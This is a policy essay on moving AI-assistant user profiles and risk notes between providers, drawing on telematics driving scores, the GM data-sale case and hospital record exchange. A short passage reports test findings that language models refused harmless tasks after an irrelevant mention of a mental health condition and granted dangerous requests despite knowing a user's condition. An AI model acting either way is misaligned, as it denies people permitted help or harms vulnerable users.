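Portability increases the danger from an abusive partner who can unlock the user's phone. The partner can already read the user's chats, but a year of conversations takes a long time to read. With the prompts that Anthropic and Google publish for switching providers, the partner can get a summary of about a page within a minute. If the user downloads the full archive to a shared computer, the ZIP file also stays there after they delete the chats. Providers could ask for the password again before an export and send an alert afterwards, though the alert might go to the phone the partner is holding.

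Some business plans let administrators export employees' conversations. If Colin imports his full history into his work account, he could be giving his manager a record of his addiction that the company had no other way to get.

An employer could also demand the file before hiring someone. Britain's Data Protection Act makes it a crime for an employer to require applicants to obtain certain medical or criminal records about themselves and hand them over. But the Act counts something as a health record only if it was made by or on behalf of a health professional, so a chatbot's notes about an addiction probably don't qualify, although they may be more revealing than a doctor's.

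Police with the right legal order can get a user's data from a provider whether or not it is portable, but after a transfer they can get it from two providers. Deleting the old account should remove the extra copy, though not always immediately. In May 2025, an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers were suing it over copyright. OpenAI had to keep doing this until September.

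Downloading a profile to a phone can expose it to a border search that it would avoid if it stayed with the provider. A 2018 directive allows US border officers to search what is stored on a traveler's phone, but not to use the phone to fetch data that exists only on a company's servers. British police can examine phones at ports and airports under counter-terrorism law without grounds to suspect the traveler. A direct transfer between two providers would leave no file on the phone, but the user would lose the chance to read the profile before sending it.

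Some of the people exposed aren't users. Colin's sister lent him money, and he has probably told his assistant why she could afford to and what her husband thought of it. She never agreed to either provider's terms. If Colin imports his archive, a second company will have those details too, and she can hardly ask it to delete information she doesn't know it has.

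## What happened when driving scores moved between companies?

No study has followed a risk profile from one AI provider to another, but companies in the car business have been passing on similar data for years. In telematics, a device in the car or an app on the driver's phone records how, when and where a person drives. An insurer turns these records into a score and uses it to set the driver's premium. The score reflects hard braking, speeding, looking at a phone and driving late at night (Hill, 2024). Safe drivers can save as much as 30% or 40%, according to Consumers' Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, while others may save nothing.

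A driving score, like Colin's payday pattern, is a company's conclusion about one person's risk, based on months of behavior. Hill reports that drivers have trouble finding out their own scores, although insurers can get them.

### What monitoring did to drivers

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies the first major monitoring program in American car insurance, run by a large, unnamed insurer. The data covers more than a million drivers in 22 states from 2012 to 2016, along with the prices that the insurer's main competitors would have charged the same people. New customers could agree to plug a device into their car for up to six months. It tracked mileage, night driving, high speed and harsh braking, and drivers got feedback on their driving. Volunteers received an immediate discount, 4.6% on average. When they renewed, the insurer used their score to set a further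 discount or a surcharge, and the average volunteer paid about 7% less.

Monitoring began when a customer joined, and Jin and Vasserman couldn't see how people's claims had developed before that, so they looked at what happened when the device came out. They estimated this equation:

$$C_{it} = \alpha + \tau\,m_i + \omega\,\text{post}_t + \theta\,m_i\,\text{post}_t + x_{it}'\beta + \varepsilon_{it}$$

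$C_{it}$ is the number of claims that driver $i$ filed in half-year $t$. $m_i$ is 1 for drivers who completed the monitoring, $\text{post}_t$ is 1 after the monitoring period ends, and $x_{it}$ contains everything the insurer normally uses to set prices, such as age, car and accident history. The key number, $\theta$, measures how much more monitored drivers' claims rose after monitoring than other drivers' claims did.

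Monitored drivers filed an estimated 0.009 fewer claims per half-year with the device than without it, a 23% reduction. They had driven with it for an average of 142 days, so a full half-year of monitoring would have reduced claims by about 30%. Jin and Vasserman therefore report that drivers became 30% safer while monitored. This figure doesn't capture any good habits that drivers kept after monitoring ended.

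Safer drivers were also more likely to volunteer. During the monitoring period, volunteers filed 0.014 fewer claims than comparable drivers who weren't monitored. The device accounts for 0.009 of that difference, or 64%, and the rest existed before monitoring. The scores also predicted later claims. In the half-year after monitoring, the fifth of volunteers with the best scores had 60% fewer claims than the unmonitored drivers, and the fifth with the worst had 40% more.

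These findings cover only drivers who chose to take part. Jin and Vasserman point out that drivers who declined may be less able to change how they drive, so the effect on an average driver is probably smaller than 30%.

### A rule that makes the insurer share

The insurer kept its scores private, and Jin and Vasserman found no trace of them in competitors' price filings. They then modeled the market and simulated a rule requiring the insurer to disclose its monitoring data to competitors. They compare this rule to the GDPR's right to portability, and in the abstract of a revised version, they call it a "data portability policy".

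In the model, the average driver dislikes being monitored and would agree only for an expected gain of at least $93, so the insurer has to offer a discount to attract volunteers. It earns the money back at renewal, when it knows which customers are safer than their records suggest and can keep them without passing on all the savings from their lower risk.

Suppose an insurer spends $75 on a discount and a device, and learns that a driver costs $100 a year less to insure than her age and car suggest. It takes $30 a year off her premium and keeps the other $70. After two years it has made $140 and is $65 ahead. If a competitor can see her score and offers her $80 off, the insurer has to match the offer to keep her. It then makes only $40 in two years and has lost $35 on her, so next time it will offer a smaller discount to volunteers, and fewer people will volunteer. (These numbers are invented.)

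The simulation produced the following results:

| | Prices the insurer actually charged | Most profitable prices, data private | Most profitable prices, data shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount for volunteering | 4.6% | 22.1% | 8.3% |
| Share of all drivers in the market who are monitored | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Gain to consumers, per driver per year | baseline | $4.70 | $2.20 |
| Insurer's profit, per driver per year | $46.50 | $61.20 | $49.30 |
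| Competitors' profit, per driver per year | $149.20 | $138.20 | $147.10 |

Jin and Vasserman conclude from comparing the last two columns that sharing reduces monitoring and makes consumers worse off. Monitoring is slightly higher under the sharing rule than under the prices the insurer actually charged, and consumers are $2.20 better off. But the last column also assumes that the insurer can set its most profitable prices, which regulators and its own management had kept it from doing. The table therefore doesn't show what would have happened if a regulator had imposed sharing on this insurer and changed nothing else.

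In the model, safety falls only slightly because few drivers volunteer for monitoring under any of the three arrangements. Between the second and third columns, the monitored share of the market falls by one percentage point, or about 1,000 of every 100,000 drivers. Going by the measured effect, those 1,000 drivers would file about a dozen more claims per half-year, compared with a total of roughly 5,000 for all 100,000.

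Several assumptions push the result towards less monitoring. The most important is that the insurer has to pay drivers for their data with a discount, because the result depends on that discount shrinking. The model also assumes that competitors receive complete, credible scores for free, for good and bad drivers, and that none of them runs its own monitoring program. Jin and Vasserman expect that competing programs wouldn't change the result much because few drivers take part. The model covers only two periods, so it leaves out anything competitors might invent later with better data.

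They suggest a compromise modeled on patents, in which the company that collects the data has exclusive use of it for a short time and then has to share it. This might suit driving habits, which seem fairly stable, but it would work badly for Colin. He needs the new assistant to be careful in his first weeks with it, and the payday pattern may no longer hold after a year.

### How driving data reached insurers

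In practice, driving data reached insurers by another route. A modern car can record its owner's driving without a plug-in device. Carmakers sold these records to two data brokers, LexisNexis Risk Solutions and Verisk Analytics, which compiled a report on each driver and sold the reports to insurers. An insurer could therefore learn how someone drove without having monitored them or offered them a discount.

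The Record's *FTC proposes 5-year ban on GM selling sensitive driver info* reports that General Motors (GM) agreed to supply Verisk with names, addresses, vehicle identification numbers, mileage, and data on hard braking, acceleration and driving above 80 miles per hour. Almost three years later, GM signed a similar contract with LexisNexis that added time stamps and seat belt use. The brokers used the vehicle identification number to link each event to a person.

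These records lack context, so a driver who brakes hard because a child has run into the road gets the same entry as one who brakes hard after following too closely. The plaintiffs in a class action against GM and the brokers call the data inaccurate and misleading, according to the complaint published by CPM Legal.

### The General Motors case

From 2016 to 2024, GM enrolled millions of people in a feature called Smart Driver. GM told them that the feature would help them drive more safely and that the company wouldn't share their data with insurers without permission, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Leads States in $220M Settlement With GM* (2026). Most customers signed up at the dealership while buying a car. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that dealership staff allegedly got bonuses for enrolling people,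 and that a single sign-up covered both Smart Driver and OnStar, GM's emergency and navigation service. Some customers didn't know they had Smart Driver.

GM sold the data anyway. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that GM sold records of every instance of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving, and precise locations recorded as often as every three seconds. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* puts the number of drivers at nearly 10.3 million. The two brokers paid GM about $20 million in total, according to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026). If both figures cover the same sales, GM received about $2 per driver.

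Insurers used the reports to set prices and sometimes to refuse coverage. Volvoikar (2026) describes a woman whose premium rose by 80% after GM shared 603 records of her driving. Her case is probably extreme, and premiums also rise for other reasons. The FTC's and the states' announcements don't give an average increase. Some careful drivers may have paid less because of their reports.

The secrecy also removed much of the possible safety benefit. Drivers in Jin and Vasserman's study knew their insurer was watching and that money depended on how they drove. GM's customers could see their own driving data, but those who didn't know insurers would see it too had no financial reason to brake more gently.

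California was an exception. GM sold the data of hundreds of thousands of drivers there too, despite promising not to share it, but the state's investigation found that their premiums hadn't gone up. California's ban on using driving data to set insurance prices probably protected them.

GM also told more than 370,000 customers that it wasn't monitoring them when it was. According to the states, it later removed these customers from the program without telling them and left the brokers and insurers with the data it had already sold.

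GM ended Smart Driver in 2024, after the New York Times exposed the sales. The FTC announced its case in January 2025 and issued a final order a year later. The order bans GM for five years from giving driving and location data to consumer reporting agencies, the legal category that includes the two brokers. For 20 years, GM must get express consent before it collects, uses or shares such data, and must let customers obtain a copy or ask for deletion. The order also covers inferences, because its definition of driver data, quoted by the FTC, includes data that an algorithm derives from the original records.

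The order is weaker on data GM has already sold. GM must ask the companies that received the data to delete it, and must stop sharing data with any company that doesn't confirm receiving the request. But a company can confirm receipt without deleting anything.

Two trade associations, one for insurers and one for data companies, asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban. The insurers' association argued that the ban would harm consumers, limit competition in telematics and burden smaller insurers. This concern is reasonable, since a small insurer may not be able to afford its own monitoring program. The FTC (2026) replied that GM's customers can still send their driving data directly to their insurer through a phone app or a device in the car. Drivers can therefore still get a discount, and they know who receives their data.

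In May 2026, California announced a $12.75 million settlement with GM, subject to court approval, that requires the company to delete most of the driving data it had kept. On 29 October, GM agreed to pay $220 million to 36 other states' attorneys general, about eleven times what it reportedly earned from the two brokers. It must also collect less data and train dealership staff not to enroll customers without their approval. Texas sued separately in 2024, and its case was still open when the 36 states settled.

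### A record that the driver carries

Drivers in the European Union can take a much simpler record to a new insurer. The EU's Motor Insurance Directive entitles them to a statement listing the claims other people made against their insurance over at least the previous five years, or confirming that there were none. Better Regulation's *Article 16 Statement relating to the third party liability claims* reproduces the rule. The old insurer must provide the statement within 15 days of a request, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library.

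All insurers use the same form for claims history statements, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1855* (2024). It has sections for the insurer, the policyholder, the vehicles, the contracts, the claims and other relevant factors. An insurer must treat a statement from another EU country like one from its own country, which the GDPR's portability right does not require. Insurers still decide how much a claim affects the price. The Cypriot insurer Genikes Insurance commits to being open about this in its *policy on the use of claims history statements* (2025).

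The statement records events, so the driver can check it. If it wrongly says she hit a parked car in 2023, she can dispute that entry. A label like "high-risk driver" gives her nothing specific to dispute, and a new insurer can't tell how the old one arrived at it.

The drawback is that most claims statements contain very little. Drivers in Jin and Vasserman's data caused about one liability claim every ten years, and at that rate most people would have an empty five-year record. After a few months, a telematics score can distinguish between two drivers with empty records.

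A comparable record for Colin would list dated events, such as the day he joined the self-exclusion scheme and the day he banned football odds. He could check it in a minute, but it would leave out the payday pattern. It would also be less reliable than an insurer's record, because an insurer investigates a claim before paying it, while a chatbot usually has only the user's word.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

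Driving scores resemble the risk profiles that AI providers build. Both take months of behavior to produce, and the company that produces them normally keeps them. Both also help predict who will get hurt, and sending a copy costs almost nothing.

However, insurers have to pay people to be monitored, while users tell an AI assistant about their lives because they want help. A sharing rule would therefore do little to reduce how much raw information AI providers collect. It could still reduce what they spend on interpreting it, which is a smaller version of the problem in Jin and Vasserman's model.

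The 30% improvement in safety probably doesn't carry over to AI users either, because monitoring could make them less honest. A driver who brakes gently to impress her insurer is safer. But if Colin knows that his remarks will follow him to the next company and hides a relapse to keep his profile clean, he is in as much danger as before and the assistant can no longer detect it.

How the recipient uses the information matters most. An insurer that learns a driver is risky charges her more, so sharing a bad score harms her. An assistant that learns Colin is at risk should take more care with him, which can help him even though the information is unflattering. This holds only while companies use the profile to protect him. GM also presented its data collection as a way to help drivers, and if a lender bought Colin's profile, he would be in the same position as GM's customers.

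Insurers also find out whether their scores are right. If drivers with bad scores have no more accidents than anyone else, the score is useless and the insurer loses money by relying on it. An AI provider seldom learns whether a user relapsed. Even if it did, a user who stayed well might never have been at risk, or might have stayed well because the assistant was careful. A wrong risk profile could therefore pass through several companies without anyone noticing the error.

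Drivers want their score to follow them to a new insurer only if it is good. If enough safe drivers share theirs, insurers may start to assume that anyone who doesn't is dangerous, which would leave drivers little real choice about sharing. Jin and Vasserman found that this didn't happen in the market they studied, partly because so many people dislike being monitored that a refusal reveals little about how they drive.

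Most AI users have no similar reason to share a clean risk profile, since assistants already treat them normally without one. Proof of age and approval for restricted help are closer to a good driving score, because the user gains something by sharing them. If assistants began to restrict people with clean profiles less, users could face the same pressure to share notes on mental health or addiction. Colin might then have to choose between handing over his history and looking as if he had something worse to hide.

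## What happens when safety warnings follow patients between hospitals?

Hospitals are a closer comparison for AI assistants than car insurers, because a doctor who receives a warning about a patient is supposed to take more care, whereas an insurer would charge more. Hospitals have also shared safety warnings long enough for the problems to be known.

An electronic health record is a hospital or practice's digital file of a patient's diagnoses, medicines, allergies and test results. American hospitals buy the software for these records from competing companies, the best known being Epic. For years, a record written in one company's system was hard to open in another's.

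### Rules that make hospitals share

The US government favors a data standard called FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). It splits a record into small units, such as one allergy or one prescription, which other software can request over the internet. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department (HHS), certifies health record software. In October 2026 it dropped 14 of its 60 certification criteria and revised seven more, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. In the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says the cuts clear the way for new FHIR-based requirements. It also anticipates products that combine FHIR with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for supplying language models with outside information.

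Some medical records already reach consumer AI this way. In July, HealthEx launched a "wallet" that brings people's records into AI services (Pennic, 2026, *HealthEx Unveils TEFCA-Accredited HealthEx Wallet & Partners with Sharecare*). An American with a diagnosed gambling disorder might one day import the diagnosis from a clinic instead of from a chatbot they used before.

A standard is of little use if companies refuse to send data. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 therefore prohibits information blocking, which means unreasonably interfering with the exchange or use of electronic health information. There are exceptions, such as protecting privacy or preventing harm. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, the detailed rules took effect in April 2021, enforcement against software developers and exchange networks began in September 2023, and penalties for healthcare providers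 followed in July 2024. A developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation. ONC's *Enforcement Alert* lists the hospitals and clinicians that can be penalized under Medicare, the public insurance program for older people.

The government was slow to use these powers. According to another law firm, Alston & Bird (2026), ONC announced only in February 2026 that it had begun sending formal letters of nonconformity. The October rule also postponed proposed changes to the definition of information blocking, and the EHR Association (2026), which represents software makers, welcomed the delay. In *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking*, Olsen (2026) reports that fewer companies may now be obstructing exchange but that some could be doing it often.

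The Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA), which went live in late 2023, connects the networks that hospitals already belong to. ONC sets the policy, an outside body supervises, and a few approved networks link directly to each other (ASTP/ONC, *Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA) Update*, 2026). A hospital that joins one network can query hospitals in all the others. In June 2026, HHS announced that the number of records exchanged had grown from 10 million to more than a billion in less than a year. The veterans' and military health systems joined in November (Pennic, *HHS Welcomes VA and Defense Health to TEFCA to Unify Care*, 2026). These figures are for records sent, and doctors may have read only a small fraction of them.

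Making records easier to exchange has also made them easier to misuse. Epic has sued a health information network over alleged misuse of records, and a telehealth company has admitted in an Epic court case to sharing records improperly, according to Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability*. HHS has since paid for closer oversight of TEFCA and more reviews of its members.

Patients are gaining rights too. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that a rule HHS issued in November sets a 15-day deadline for giving patients access to their records and makes transfers to personal health apps free. The GDPR allows a month or more for access.

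### How an allergy warning travels

Ruth, an invented patient, is 46. When she was six, she got a rash while taking amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. She mentions this to a nurse at her local hospital, who adds it to her record. FHIR has a standard form for allergies, and a careful entry for Ruth would look like this:

| Field | Ruth's entry | Other options include |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Penicillin, with a code from a standard vocabulary | Any coded drug or food |
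| Type | Allergy | Intolerance, such as an upset stomach |
| Clinical status | Active | Inactive, resolved |
| Verification | Unconfirmed | Confirmed, refuted, entered in error |
| Criticality | Low | High, unable to assess |
| Reaction | Rash | Anaphylaxis, nausea |
| Last occurrence | 1986 | |

Most of these fields are optional. If the nurse is in a hurry and enters only "penicillin", nobody can tell Ruth's childhood rash from a reaction that nearly killed someone last year. If the nurse types "PCN – rash as a child" into a comment box, a person can understand it, but the software has no code to compare with a prescription, so it may never show a warning.

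Two years later, Ruth gets pneumonia while visiting another city. The hospital there queries the network for her record, which means finding the right Ruth. The United States has no national patient number, and in 1998 Congress barred the health department from spending money on one. Software therefore compares names, birth dates, addresses and other details. A common method gives each field that agrees a weight and adds the weights up:

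$$w = \sum_i \log_2 \frac{m_i}{u_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the probability that field $i$ agrees if the two records belong to the same person, and $u_i$ is the probability if they belong to different people. Suppose the surnames agree in 95% of true matches. If one stranger in 10,000 shares Ruth's surname, agreement adds $\log_2(0.95/0.0001)$, or about 13 points. If one in 50 shares it, agreement adds fewer than 6. The public hospital system in Houston counted 2,488 patients named Maria Garcia, and 231 of them shared a birth date with another Maria Garcia.

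The hospital accepts a match if the total reaches a set threshold. It misses Ruth's record if the threshold is strict and she has married and moved, but with a loose threshold it may list a stranger's allergies instead of hers. AI users who carry their own summary to a new provider avoid this problem, unless they share an account with someone.

Once the record arrives, someone at the second hospital has to compare its allergy list with the local one and decide what to add. If nobody does this, the warning stays in an attached document that the prescribing software doesn't check. After someone adds a penicillin allergy to the local list, the software displays an alert when a doctor orders amoxicillin, because the drug belongs to the penicillin group. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, usually after choosing a reason from a list.

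### Fewer tests, but little evidence on harm

*Outcomes From Health Information Exchange*, a review by Hersh, Totten and colleagues (2015), found 34 studies of what happens when healthcare organizations share records. Most compared patients whose doctors used shared records to those whose doctors didn't.

| Outcome measured | Studies | Result with shared records |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | 6 | Fewer in all four emergency department studies, mixed elsewhere |
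| X-rays and other scans | 9 | Fewer in all seven emergency department studies, mixed elsewhere |
| Hospital admissions | 8 | Fewer in five, no reduction in three |
| Readmissions | 2 | Fewer in one, no reduction in the other |
| Emergency department costs | 2 | Lower per patient in both |
| Death or illness | 0 | |
| Harm from sharing | 0 | |

Nearly all of this evidence concerns costs and the use of services. Fewer scans are good for patients if the scans were duplicates, but none of the studies checked whether skipping them was right in individual cases. Neither of the two randomized trials in the review found a benefit. In one, shared data helped clinicians notice that patients weren't taking their medicines as prescribed, but the patients didn't take them any more reliably afterwards.

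Later evidence is only a little better. Li, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Electronic Health Record Interoperability on Safety and Quality*, found 12 studies, including one randomized trial. Several reported safer use of medicines or fewer safety incidents, but the studies differed so much in method and quality that Li and colleagues call the overall benefit unclear. The trial covered 62 consultations and measured doctors' time and workflow. The largest study followed 241,510 hospital patients with diabetes while 17 hospitals introduced records shared with outpatient clinics. The share of patients who returned to an emergency department within 30 days stayed between 16% and 17%, and the share readmitted stayed at about 9.5%.

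In one set of incident reports that Li and colleagues describe, 209 of 2,625 reports about health software involved systems that failed to exchange information properly, and a fifth of those concerned medicines. In just over half of the 209, the problem reached the patient without causing direct harm. Reports like these probably understate the problem, because a doctor who never received a warning doesn't know there is anything to report.

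Reducing errors in medication records doesn't always make patients healthier. A trial at two Montreal hospitals, *Effect of an Electronic Medication Reconciliation Intervention on Adverse Drug Events*, tested software that helps staff compare a patient's earlier medicines with the list at discharge. The software reduced discrepancies between the lists but didn't reduce harm from drugs, emergency visits, readmissions or deaths in the next 30 days. In *Using ActionADE to create information continuity to reduce re-exposures to harmful medications*, Hau, Brasher and colleagues (2021) describe a Canadian trial that is closer to Ruth's case. It is designed to test whether passing on a record of a drug that harmed a patient stops the patient from getting it again.

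Some findings are more encouraging. *Association of Fragmented Readmissions and Electronic Information Sharing With Discharge Destination* examined 275,189 readmissions of older patients. Patients readmitted to a different hospital had 9% to 15% higher odds of going home with nursing support if the two hospitals shared information. In Scotland, where emergency staff can see a national summary from family doctors' records, 34% of clinicians surveyed said the summary had changed a clinical decision. *The role and benefits of accessing primary care patient records* reviewed that survey and 21 other studies and found no prospective controlled trials among them.

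Sharing may still prevent harm even though studies haven't proved it, since serious harm is rare enough to be hard to study. Suppose one hospital patient in 1,000 has a serious drug reaction and sharing prevents a fifth of these. A trial would need about 350,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of portable AI profiles that counted suicides or overdoses would be hard to run for the same reason.

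### Penicillin labels

About one US patient in ten has a penicillin allergy on record. When doctors test these patients, more than nine in ten can take the drug safely, according to *Evaluation and Management of Penicillin Allergy*, a 2019 review by Shenoy and colleagues. Some never had an allergy, but had a viral rash while taking penicillin or an upset stomach that somebody recorded as an allergy. Others have lost their allergy, as about 80% of people with the most dangerous kind do within ten years.

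A false penicillin allergy label can harm patients because the alternative antibiotics are often less effective against the infection or kill more of the body's useful bacteria. Blumenthal and colleagues (2018) compared 64,141 British adults who had a penicillin allergy on record with 237,258 similar adults who didn't. Over an average of six years, 6.9 per 1,000 people with the label developed MRSA, an infection that resists many antibiotics, compared with 3.9 per 1,000 without it. After adjustment for other differences, people with the label had a 69% higher risk of MRSA and a 26% higher risk of *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotic treatment. The choice of antibiotics accounted for about half of the extra MRSA risk and about a third of the extra *C. difficile* risk. The rest may reflect unmeasured differences between the groups.

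In an American study of 8,385 surgical patients, also led by Blumenthal, those with the label had about 50% higher odds of an infected wound. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for which antibiotic patients received before surgery.

Removing a penicillin allergy label is usually easy. Copaescu and colleagues (2023) ran a randomized trial with 377 adults whose history suggested a low risk. Half took a supervised dose of penicillin straight away, and the others had a skin test first. One person in each group had an allergic reaction. The trial shows that going straight to a supervised dose is safe for people like Ruth. It wasn't designed to test whether they get fewer infections afterwards.

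Even a correct test result may not last in the records. Rimawi and colleagues (2013) followed patients at one hospital after a skin test had shown no allergy. Of the 55 who came back within a year, 20 had the allergy on their record again, with no apparent reason. When several hospitals hold copies, a test at one of them corrects only that hospital's copy, and an old entry elsewhere can return with the next exchange. FHIR has a "refuted" status that a hospital can send to contradict the old copies, but a hospital that just deletes the entry has no such correction to send.

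The threshold given earlier for acting on an unverified note, $p > c/(b+c)$, assumes that the only choices are to act on it or ignore it. With penicillin, a doctor can also test for the allergy. Testing is far better than ignoring a label that might be the one in twenty that is true, and better than avoiding penicillin for life. The nearest equivalent for an AI assistant is to ask the user. Asking Colin whether gambling is still a problem takes almost no effort, but his answer is less reliable than Ruth's skin test because he can lie.

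### Opioid risk scores

An allergy entry describes an event, at least in principle, but American doctors and pharmacists also see scores that sum up a patient. States keep databases of prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs, and many display them through NarxCare, a Bamboo Health product. It gives each patient scores from 000 to 999 for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, plus a score for overdose risk. Factors that raise the scores include more prescribers and pharmacies, higher doses and overlapping prescriptions. Bamboo Health doesn't publish the full formula.

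In 2021, Cochran and colleagues compared the narcotics score with a standard questionnaire on substance use among people collecting opioids at pharmacies. They concluded that the score could be a useful first screen. But overdoses are so rare that even a good score is usually wrong about the people it flags. Suppose 200 of 100,000 patients will overdose in the next year, and a score flags 80% of them and only 5% of everyone else. It flags 160 people who will overdose and 4,990 who won't, so about 3% of the warnings are right. (These numbers are invented, and probably generous to the score.)

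A 3% chance of an overdose is a good reason to talk to the patient, offer naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and check for dangerous combinations of drugs, but not to refuse treatment. Some patients report being refused anyway. The *Wired* article *The Pain Was Unbearable. So Why Did Doctors Turn Her Away?* (Szalavitz, 2021) describes a woman with endometriosis whose hospital stopped her opioids and whose gynecologist then ended her care, citing her NarxCare report. She eventually worked out that the likely cause was her dogs' prescriptions for opioids and sedatives, which the database listed under her name.

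Nobody knows how many refusals the scores cause. In a 2019 study by Lagisetty and colleagues, researchers posing as patients on long-term opioids called 194 clinics in Michigan. About 41% of the clinics wouldn't take them, though no caller had given a score. Many doctors therefore avoid these patients even without a score, and a score may only give them another reason. Bamboo Health says its scores shouldn't be the sole basis for a decision, and under federal guidelines, doctors shouldn't dismiss patients because of what the databases show.

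Refusal can be dangerous in itself. Agnoli and colleagues (2021) studied 113,618 people on stable, high doses of opioids. Those whose doses went down had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 person-years, compared with 5.5 for the others, and more than twice the rate of mental health crises. Some doctors may have cut the dose because a patient was already in trouble, so the reduction probably didn't cause the whole difference.

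Hospitals in the US veterans' health system used a similar score to identify the patients at highest predicted risk, and had a team review their care. In a randomized trial by Strombotne and colleagues (2023), patients whose care the hospitals were required to review had 22% lower odds of dying over the following four months. This is better evidence of saved lives than anything in the two reviews of record sharing, but the trial tested the score together with a team assigned to act on it, and a busy pharmacist who sees a NarxCare score has no such team.

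An exported line such as "relapse risk: 640" would put Colin in the same position as the woman with the dogs. He couldn't find out which conversations had raised the number, or whether any about his nephew's online poker were among them.

### Alerts that doctors override

Doctors dismiss most of the drug warnings they see. A review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts, depending on the study. Topaz and colleagues (2016) found that the override rate for drug allergy alerts in a large Boston health system rose from 83% in 2004 to 88% in 2013.

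Many overrides are correct, because many alerts are wrong or irrelevant. Nanji and colleagues (2018) reviewed a sample of overrides from hospital patients and judged 60% of them appropriate. In intensive care units, Wong and colleagues (2018) found that inappropriate overrides were about six times as likely as appropriate ones to be followed by actual or potential harm from the drug. Doctors who have dismissed many irrelevant alerts may not read the next one.

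Removing bad alerts can help patients. Medical record systems once warned doctors against giving cephalosporins, another family of antibiotics, to anyone recorded as allergic to penicillin, although true cross-reactions are rare. Macy and colleagues (2021) found that after one region of the health system Kaiser Permanente switched this alert off, the odds of such patients getting a cephalosporin rose by 47% compared with a region that kept it, with no detectable increase in severe allergic reactions.

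Language models can ignore warnings or overreact to them, as doctors do, though not because of fatigue. In Kim and colleagues' tests, most models granted the dangerous request even though they had been given the user's medical condition. In Yildirim's tests, models refused harmless tasks more often after an irrelevant mention of a mental health condition, much as some pharmacists turn patients away because of a high score.

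### What hospitals have that AI providers lack

A code for penicillin allergy means the same thing in Boston as in Houston, but "at risk of relapse" has no agreed meaning. One provider might apply it to anyone who mentions a past addiction, while another reserves it for people in immediate danger. Hospitals also know who made an entry and can often ask that person about it. In an AI summary, a model usually wrote the entry, and the old provider may have since retired that model.

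Medical providers and AI companies also have different duties. A doctor who ignores a clear allergy warning can be sued or lose their license. Both the doctor and the hospital that receives the patient's information must keep it confidential. A consumer AI company mostly sets its own terms, subject to laws that weren't written for this purpose, such as the GDPR's limits on health data. Information blocking rules require a hospital's software supplier to allow the transfer of records, but no comparable rule requires OpenAI to send Colin's safety notes to Anthropic.

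Perhaps the most important difference is that a person reads the hospital's alert. A doctor who sees "penicillin allergy" can ask Ruth what happened, learn that she had a rash forty years ago, and arrange a test. An assistant normally reads a note and answers within seconds, and the user may never learn that the note affected the answer. A provider could reduce this problem by having the assistant mention the note and ask about it, but a user in crisis may not be able to correct it, and the assistant has no colleague to consult.

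There is only weak evidence from hospitals that transferring warnings makes people safer, even with shared codes, legal duties and trained readers, and much stronger evidence that a false warning can last for decades and do harm. This is a stronger objection to a bare label such as "high-risk gambler" than to the dated events in Colin's profile, which resemble a well-kept allergy entry. A new assistant would have to ask Colin about the label before it was much use.

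## Who should hold the profile, and what should it be allowed to change?

The simplest design transfers nothing and has the new assistant ask the user. RAISE's two or three questions gave roughly three quarters of the benefit of a full profile, and a fresh answer can't be out of date. There is no file to steal or old label to correct, and only one company is responsible if the advice is bad. But Colin can lie about his gambling when asked, and he can't report a payday pattern he hasn't noticed. The other designs try to supply this missing information, but they all give an additional party access to it.

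### A file the user carries

When Colin moves a pasted summary or downloaded archive between the two companies, he can read it and remove parts of it, and so can anyone else who gets hold of it. Later corrections to the original don't update the copy. The GDPR requires a company that corrects or deletes someone's data to tell the companies it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But if Colin carried the file himself, his old provider disclosed it only to him, so this rule doesn't require it to tell the new one.

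Selective Memory, a tool the Center for Democracy and Technology released in October 2026, helps users cut material from their chat history before they move it to a new provider. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, it reads an export from ChatGPT or Claude on the user's own device and uses keyword and pattern rules to flag conversations about subjects such as health, money and location. The user decides which conversations to keep and what to redact, then saves the edited file.

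Because the tool runs locally, no other company has to see the archive. But its rules match keywords, so they would probably catch "betting" and miss "I did it again on Friday and I can't tell her". Its categories also reflect ordinary privacy risks. In a war zone, revealing a person's ethnicity or a protest they attended may be more dangerous than revealing a diagnosis. The code is open, so local groups could add rules for this. For now, users have to install Python and review conversations one at a time. The Center calls the tool a demonstration to prompt AI companies to act, so it would be unfair to judge it as a finished product.

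Colin could also use Selective Memory the other way round, to find the 20 conversations about gambling among 900 and write a short safety note from them.

### Direct transfer between vetted companies

If the old provider sends the data straight to the new one, no file is left on Colin's laptop, but the old provider has to know who is receiving the data. Each platform currently does its own vetting. A startup that wanted access to people's photo albums could easily spend a couple of years on separate reviews, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *Announcing DTI’s Data Trust Registry* (2025).

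The registry replaces these reviews with a single one, which covers the company's identity, its jurisdiction, its data security, what it tells users and how users authorize a transfer. Trust Level 1 is for data that isn't sensitive. Level 2, for more sensitive data, adds an outside security audit, stronger authentication and continued protection of the data. The sender can also use the registry to confirm that it is connected to the approved company and not an impostor. The pilot far exceeded its target of ten companies, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *DTI's Data Trust Registry is now post-pilot* (2026), and Meta now uses the results when deciding who gets access to its portability tools. The Data Transfer Initiative is still working out what vetting should involve for transfers between AI services.

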